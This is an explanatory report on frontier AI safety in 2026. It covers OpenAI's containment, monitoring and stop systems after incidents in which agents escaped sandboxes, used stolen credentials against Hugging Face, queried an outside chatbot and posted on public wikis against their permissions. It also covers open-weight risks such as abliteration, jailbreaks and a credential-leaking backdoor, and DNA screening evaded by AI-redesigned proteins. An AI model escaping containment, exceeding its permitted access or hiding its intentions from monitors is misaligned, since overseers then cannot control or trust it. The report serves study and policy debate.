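OpenAI announced its first set of changes on 18 August. It cut permissions, tightened network restrictions and extended monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes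 this rule, which addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test continued after staff had traced the alert to it.

On 18 November the company set out its full approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It relies on four layers:

- Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones.
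- Monitoring and response look for unusual behaviour so that people or automatic systems can step in.

The emphasis changes as more people use the model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes the three stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Containment and monitoring |
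| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Work by outside customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind three nested barriers: the sandbox, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find weak points first.

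A failure on 20 September tested part of this approach. An agent in training found a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, which was far better than in July. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, which seems well beyond what its own 30-minute rule allowed. It then added blocks in two independent layers, a better repair than a second block in the same place.

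In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Each time a job needs output from a model, the system checks that the job still has permission to run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. If most of the delay in September came before that decision, a faster way to stop jobs would not have shortened it much.

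When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. The September incident is better evidence because the monitoring had to catch something new.

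Internal use may be the riskiest of the three stages. The strictest containment no longer applies, and employees can give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI tests each model's alignment first, but those tests can miss problems. In July, before it had traced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. It said it had paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

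Monitoring and alignment are not fully independent, either. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and the company says a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. A badly aligned model that didn't write down its intention would weaken both layers at the stage where containment is weakest. Physical and network limits work regardless of what the model writes, which is a good reason to keep some containment even during internal use.

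### Paused training and a shelved model

These changes slowed OpenAI down. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. After the September failure, it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, but the pauses lasted only weeks, and some other work continued.

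The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, much more than the 1% or so that Anthropic's latest weapons filter adds. The monitoring uses a sixth of the total computing for that work (20 units out of 120) and none of the computing for other work, so eWeek overstates the amount when it describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

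OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in tests. This was the most commercially significant loss, since the model was finished and customers could have paid for it. It is also the clearest sign that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release. OpenAI was offering a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, so it gave up one version of the model without losing its place in the market.

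Anthropic also paused work. It halted its cyber tests with outside partners and, according to its post on alignment and security at the end of August, suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies' pauses were voluntary and did not bind other developers, though by September some of the companies' leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down.

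### What outsiders can check

The basic facts of the July attack come from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had investigated the break-in before it knew who was responsible. The two companies found the same stolen credentials. Outsiders will find it much harder to check why the agents acted as they did, or whether the new safeguards work, because OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. It says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when the behaviour began,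 and the week in which OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, because they could not read so many records by hand in the time available. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A model from another developer would have been a more independent check, although OpenAI would have had to show it confidential records.

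Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without permission, but only when agents leave traces in public. Independent researchers discovered about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write to it, and had used the wikis to share answers. OpenAI later confirmed the incident, which appears to be separate from the Hugging Face attack. The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

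OpenAI's new disclosure policy lets any employee propose that the company make an incident public. If people disagree, its safety advisory group decides. The same group can examine the reviews between stages, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These arrangements may improve decisions, but they are still internal. California, which is suing OpenAI, says 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

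On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. METR's work could be especially useful because it might show whether the monitoring catches problems that OpenAI did not already know about.

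Apollo's access to OpenAI is narrower than Altman promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

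Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must either have OpenAI approve those employees in advance or notify it before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Some limits are reasonable for security, but the missed warnings of May and June concerned what staff knew and whom they told, which model records alone may not reveal.

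METR has asked for outside experts to get more access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. For now, developers can decide which outsiders get access. Anthropic signed its own agreement with METR in September, a day after the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI.

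## Kimi K3 and models that anyone can download

Vetting, misuse filters and containment all require a developer to control the computers that run its model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gave up that control over Kimi K3, its strongest model, when it published the model's weights in summer 2026. Government testers had already found that Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a simulated company network by itself. How long American developers can usefully restrict a dangerous ability now depends partly on how soon a company like Moonshot publishes a model that has it.

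### What a developer gives up

Publishing the weights permanently removes every safeguard that depends on hosting the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer see requests, block dangerous answers, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, but users can avoid them by running the model privately.

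| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Cover every request | Cover only users who keep them |
| Monitoring and bans | Can stop a customer | Cannot reach private copies |
| Withdrawal | Takes hours | Impossible |
| Repairs | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who download them |
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Users can remove it |
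| Filtered training data | Leaves gaps in the model's knowledge | Gaps remain until someone retrains the model |

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but it is easy to remove. A common method, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, harmful or not. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and anyone can repeat the search. Peter Garraghan, founder of Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

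Mindgard also jailbroke an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, and says it obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. The exercise took a week. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and got no answer. Even a quick fix would have protected only Moonshot's own service and people who chose to download the new version.

Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that whoever runs an open-weight model becomes responsible for its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Honest users also face a new danger, because a stranger may have altered the copy they download. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small Alibaba model. When the model encountered the backdoor's trigger while working as a coding assistant, it disclosed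 the coding project's credentials.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one the developer published. This check cannot reveal whether the developer itself trained something unwelcome into the model.

Size still prevents some people from running a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. But a criminal group can rent servers, and a capable model can be smaller. GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai announced a month after Kimi K3, has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

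### What the two models can do

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit it can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

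GLM-5.2 was also less reliable than closed models of similar ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model often completed the early stages of long attack scenarios but did not finish any of them.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched its hosted version on 16 July. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In this comparison, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading US models step 28.5.

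Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network had no defenders. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The testers had switched off the US models' filters to measure their full abilities. The public gets those models with the filters on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network. A criminal whom Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger closed model.

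Low prices also help attackers, who can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Findings about GLM-5.2's refusals seem to conflict. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. In biology, it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many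 more than US models.

SaferAI's result therefore does not mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses. CAISI's result is not very reassuring, because an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose. CAISI also tested the model with its refusal training intact, and anyone who downloads the model can remove that training.

### How much time the lag buys

AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones by pairing each open model with a closed model that performed similarly and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it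 has only a few simulated networks.

Using an index that combines tests of many abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The overall gap may have widened while the cyber gap narrowed, since a developer can concentrate on one skill. Interconnects, a publication about AI models, objects that Epoch AI and CAISI both use simple test set-ups, without the coding tools that models train with. Better tools could widen or narrow the gap.

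Anthropic offered Mythos to its first partners on 7 April. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match it between early August and early November. Anthropic expected other developers to take longer, six to 12 months. Suppose again that defenders have 4,000 serious flaws to fix and can fix 200 a month. They would fix 800 in four months or 1,400 in seven, so most would still be unfixed when attackers catch up.

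The past lag may not hold for Mythos. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made, and Kimi K3 had not repeated it in July. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The cyber scores came from Z.ai itself, so they are weak evidence that an open model had caught up.

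Selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The two-week delay was a reasonable precaution but far too short to clear a backlog, because each serious open-source flaw that Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch.

Stricter vetting would not have given defenders more time, because another company would have published a comparable model on the same day whether Anthropic had admitted ten partners or 1,000. Developers can make better use of a fixed period by admitting defenders early and paying for patches.

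Defenders keep some of their advantage when the period ends, because by then the closed developers will probably have a better model. But this only helps organizations that have access to the newer model and install updates quickly, so a hospital with old software gains very little.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Once a model's weights are published, a safeguard can last only if it is part of the weights and hard to remove. The most promising method so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tests how well this method holds up when someone who has the weights tries to give the model that knowledge.

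The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two terms linked to dangerous biology. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

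The team measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology, chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test and showed no loss of ability outside biology.

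The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

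Filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, and did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore fill some gaps in its knowledge, although its user could also run the search and read the results himself. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no defence held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

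The fine-tuning attack also took little computing power, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, noting that the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a lone attacker, but not a state. An attacker might also get an unfiltered open model to write the text, so one developer's filter protects less if others publish models without one.

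Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model may be better at working out missing facts from harmless ones. Multiple-choice questions also cannot measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. The method costs so little that developers of open models have good reason to use it, but nobody should rely on it alone for a model that could otherwise help build a biological weapon.

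### Why this works less well for hacking

O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but badly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking skill seems closer to a general tendency, for three reasons.

Exploiting software flaws takes mostly ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how a program handles memory can fix a flaw or exploit it, so a filter broad enough to remove the skill would also make the model much less useful to programmers. Z.ai and Moonshot both promote their models for coding and are unlikely to accept that.

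A hacker can also supply most of the necessary facts. ExploitBench gives the model the flawed program and the patch that fixes it, so the model has to reason about material it has been given. Filtered models provided the least protection when the relevant information was supplied in this way.

A model can practise hacking on a computer and get immediate feedback on whether an attack worked, so reinforcement learning could restore missing hacking skills without any dangerous documents. Biology experiments require a laboratory and take much longer. Someone planning a biological attack also has to obtain physical materials, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them.

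For cyber skills, then, most of the protection has to come from testing models before release and patching software quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe. This is more sensible than treating all open models alike, since most of them pose little danger, but it requires someone with the authority to block a release. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, but neither had authority over Moonshot, which went ahead.

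### Can chip controls widen the gap?

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips, so the controls can make it harder for a Chinese company to build one, although the United States can't forbid the company to publish it.

Some of the best evidence that export controls matter comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, he told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, in remarks that leaked in July 2026. Huawei could give him 16,000, or 8%. It expected to make 750,000 chips in the year for all Chinese AI companies, so DeepSeek's full order would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable".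 He may have wanted to blame a supplier for slow progress, but he would seem to have little reason to exaggerate such a problem to investors.

Companies can also get around the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. In July, Congress was considering a bill for each problem. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from US cloud providers, which they can otherwise do even when they cannot buy the chips.

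The main objection is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts this but argues that the delay the controls cause matters more, because even Liang thinks China will need years to catch up. He adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a temporary lead in computing could become permanent.

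The answer depends largely on when the most dangerous abilities arrive. Controls will slow Chinese developers when it matters most if those abilities arrive within about three years. If they take ten, China may have its own supply by then, and the United States will have used up its influence early. The speed of progress in 2026 makes the shorter timeline more plausible. But Hashim's hope that one country could gain a permanent lead would worry anyone concerned about concentrated power.

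Chip controls are a blunt way to limit open weights. They slow harmless Chinese research along with dangerous models, and they don't affect models already published or open models from other countries, such as those from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The controls could lengthen the lag, but one sufficiently capable release would end it for everyone.

### The dispute over distillation

Some US officials see distillation as the larger problem. In July Kratsios and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described Chinese companies' training on the outputs of American models as stealing. Researchers at Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity investigations and suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

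Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their models' ability comes from distillation and how much from their own research. The government was considering sanctions, such as putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which would discourage American companies from using Kimi. Sanctions might deter some future distillation, but they would not remove abilities a model had already gained from it or recall the model's weights.

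The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly on exploits. If American filters blocked most answers containing exploits, Moonshot would have had few to copy. Misuse classifiers would then also keep dangerous skills out of models trained on the answers. This explanation is unproven, and Moonshot may have just put less effort into exploits.

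If distillation accounts for much of the progress, American developers can lengthen the lag by detecting accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic already filters for this. But better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, as Anthropic has acknowledged.

### The case for open weights

In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness makes advanced AI more accessible and lets more people find and fix weaknesses. They also said defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Some signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI "should be great for chips".

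Open models also have benefits. AISI, which takes their risks seriously, points out that organizations can run them without sending data to the developer and pay only for computing. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Providers also can't change or withdraw a copy that a user already has, so a downloaded open model would have kept working when the US order in June cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Mythos.

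The best practical example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what the attackers' code did. The models' safeguards wrongly classified this as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, CBS News reported.

A vetting programme could in principle have solved the same problem, but only if Hugging Face had joined before it needed help. Anthropic now aims to answer the simplest applications within two days, but even that would be slow against agents that gained administrator access in under 13 hours. An open model on a company's own servers is a useful backup because it still works when a developer's filter or approval process blocks or delays the work.

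The example gives less support for releasing every new frontier model immediately. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough to analyse malicious code and would not refuse to do it. An older open model might be enough, and it would still be available if the newest weights were released several months later.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a blog post a few days later. According to CBS News, he did not accept that open weights help people build better safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to hinder that work. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome. But it can point to cases in which control of a model mattered. For example, it found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them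 and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If those people had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would not have been able to see what they were doing.

The letter's signatories are right that open weights help researchers find weaknesses. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how well filtering works. But Amodei has the better argument about repairs. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, its developer publishes an update and users install it to protect themselves. An attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse his requests, and he can keep using the old copy.

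## Screening DNA orders, a check outside the AI developer

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine has escaped every safeguard its developer controls, but he still needs physical material to build a virus. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of these companies check both the sequence and the customer. The check is the same whether the customer learned what to order from Claude, a jailbroken rival, a stolen model or a textbook.

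DNA synthesis is a physical bottleneck because many harmful projects require it and a limited number of suppliers control it. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call it a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein. Export controls on chips also use a physical bottleneck, in their case to restrict the training of models, but hacking has no comparable step.

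A check outside the developer's control is also less likely to fail at the same time as the developer's own safeguards. Suppose a model's filters and DNA suppliers' screening each stop 90% of harmful projects. If the two fail independently, 1% of projects get past both. If the attackers switch to a model without filters, 10% get through, whereas all of them would without screening.

### How a supplier checks an order

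In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private companies began working on ways to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Someone who wanted to make a virus this way would need its sequence, the DNA, and the skill to turn that DNA into a working virus. Suppliers can intervene when that person orders the DNA.

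Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It can compare the DNA letters or the protein that the DNA encodes. The protein comparison can reveal a resemblance even when someone has changed the letters, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. If the match is close enough, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a flagged gene, and the supplier can then decide to make it.

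Many DNA suppliers follow a common screening procedure through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, an executive at one such supplier, describes the arrangement in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* as useful but "largely an honor system". He says screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

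AI can also make screening less effective. Protein design tools can rewrite a protein so that it should still work but no longer looks much like the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening software would recognize harmful proteins redesigned this way. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems, heise online reported. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study.

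The researchers kept the problem confidential while they worked on fixes with four DNA synthesis companies and the makers of the software. They published in October 2025, after the makers released their patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

The study was entirely computational, so nobody knows how many of the variants would work as real proteins. A variant that evades the software but does nothing in a cell is useless to an attacker, so the chance of obtaining a working toxin in a single attempt is probably lower than 3%.

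Unlike a repair to an open-weight model, an update to a supplier's screening software applies to every later order. An attacker can still look for a supplier that has not updated its software.

The patches also don't change the basic method. Most screening checks for resemblance to a known threat, so different companies' tools are likely to miss the same dangerous proteins, those unlike any known threat. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that would predict what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. It argues that this is feasible because working proteins must satisfy physical and chemical constraints, which a model can learn. The proposal starts with toxins because they are the easiest case, and leaves the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease until later.

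### Could a novice use the DNA?

Screening adds the most protection when a customer is able to do something dangerous with the DNA. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

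The tasks modelled making a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models ran without safety classifiers, so these do not explain the AI group's low completion rate.

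Nine successes are too few to settle the question. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

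The other results suggest a modest benefit. 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group typically succeeded about six days earlier. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with AI making no difference or even lowering the chance of success.

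Participants struggled partly because they lacked manual skill, but also because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND analysed the transcripts and also found that the advice was often incorrect, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could correct that advice, so the result may not last. Participants received the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in its final weeks, and those models are now more than a year old.

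The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, and its members would benefit from a finding that AI gives little help. But a funder would have found it hard to influence the main result, because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial did not test screening, because participants chose their materials from a stocked inventory instead of buying them. It does help show what screening adds. In 2025, about 94% of these beginners failed with or without AI, even though they were given a laboratory and the DNA. Inexperience will probably become less of a barrier as models improve, and it was never one for trained biologists, whereas a supplier's check applies to both groups.

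### How an order can escape the check

The simplest way around screening is to find a supplier that doesn't do it. Gammack points out that a company that screens pays for the screening and may then lose the order to one that doesn't. He has a commercial interest in rules that would bind his competitors, but his argument is sound, and the rules he is asking for would bind his own company too.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also supported the novice trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those had a 90% chance of catching a particular order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did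 not screen would never fail. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to keep attackers unsure about which suppliers might let an order through.

An attacker might also split an order, buying short pieces from several suppliers and joining them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has warned of this, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which cites the journal *Science*. The Microsoft study's team has since tested the four patched tools on short fragments of redesigned proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and that upgrades improved the other two. This makes splitting harder, but each supplier still sees only its own orders, so suppliers would need some way to compare records to catch an order split among them.

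Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so there is no outside supplier to screen the order, and the check has to be built into the machine. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many machines already in use have no such check. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, so some dangerous projects might never be screened.

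### Rules in the United States

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a screening policy that requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces a 2024 framework. The table compares the two, based on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and a summary of the older rules by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

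| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA that triggers a check | 200 nucleotides at first | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software and suppliers |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and the makers of screening software |
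| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that approved software has not cleared |
| Whose purchases it covers | Those made with federal research money | The same |

An institution can lose its funding immediately for a violation and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy, though Esvelt expects this to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

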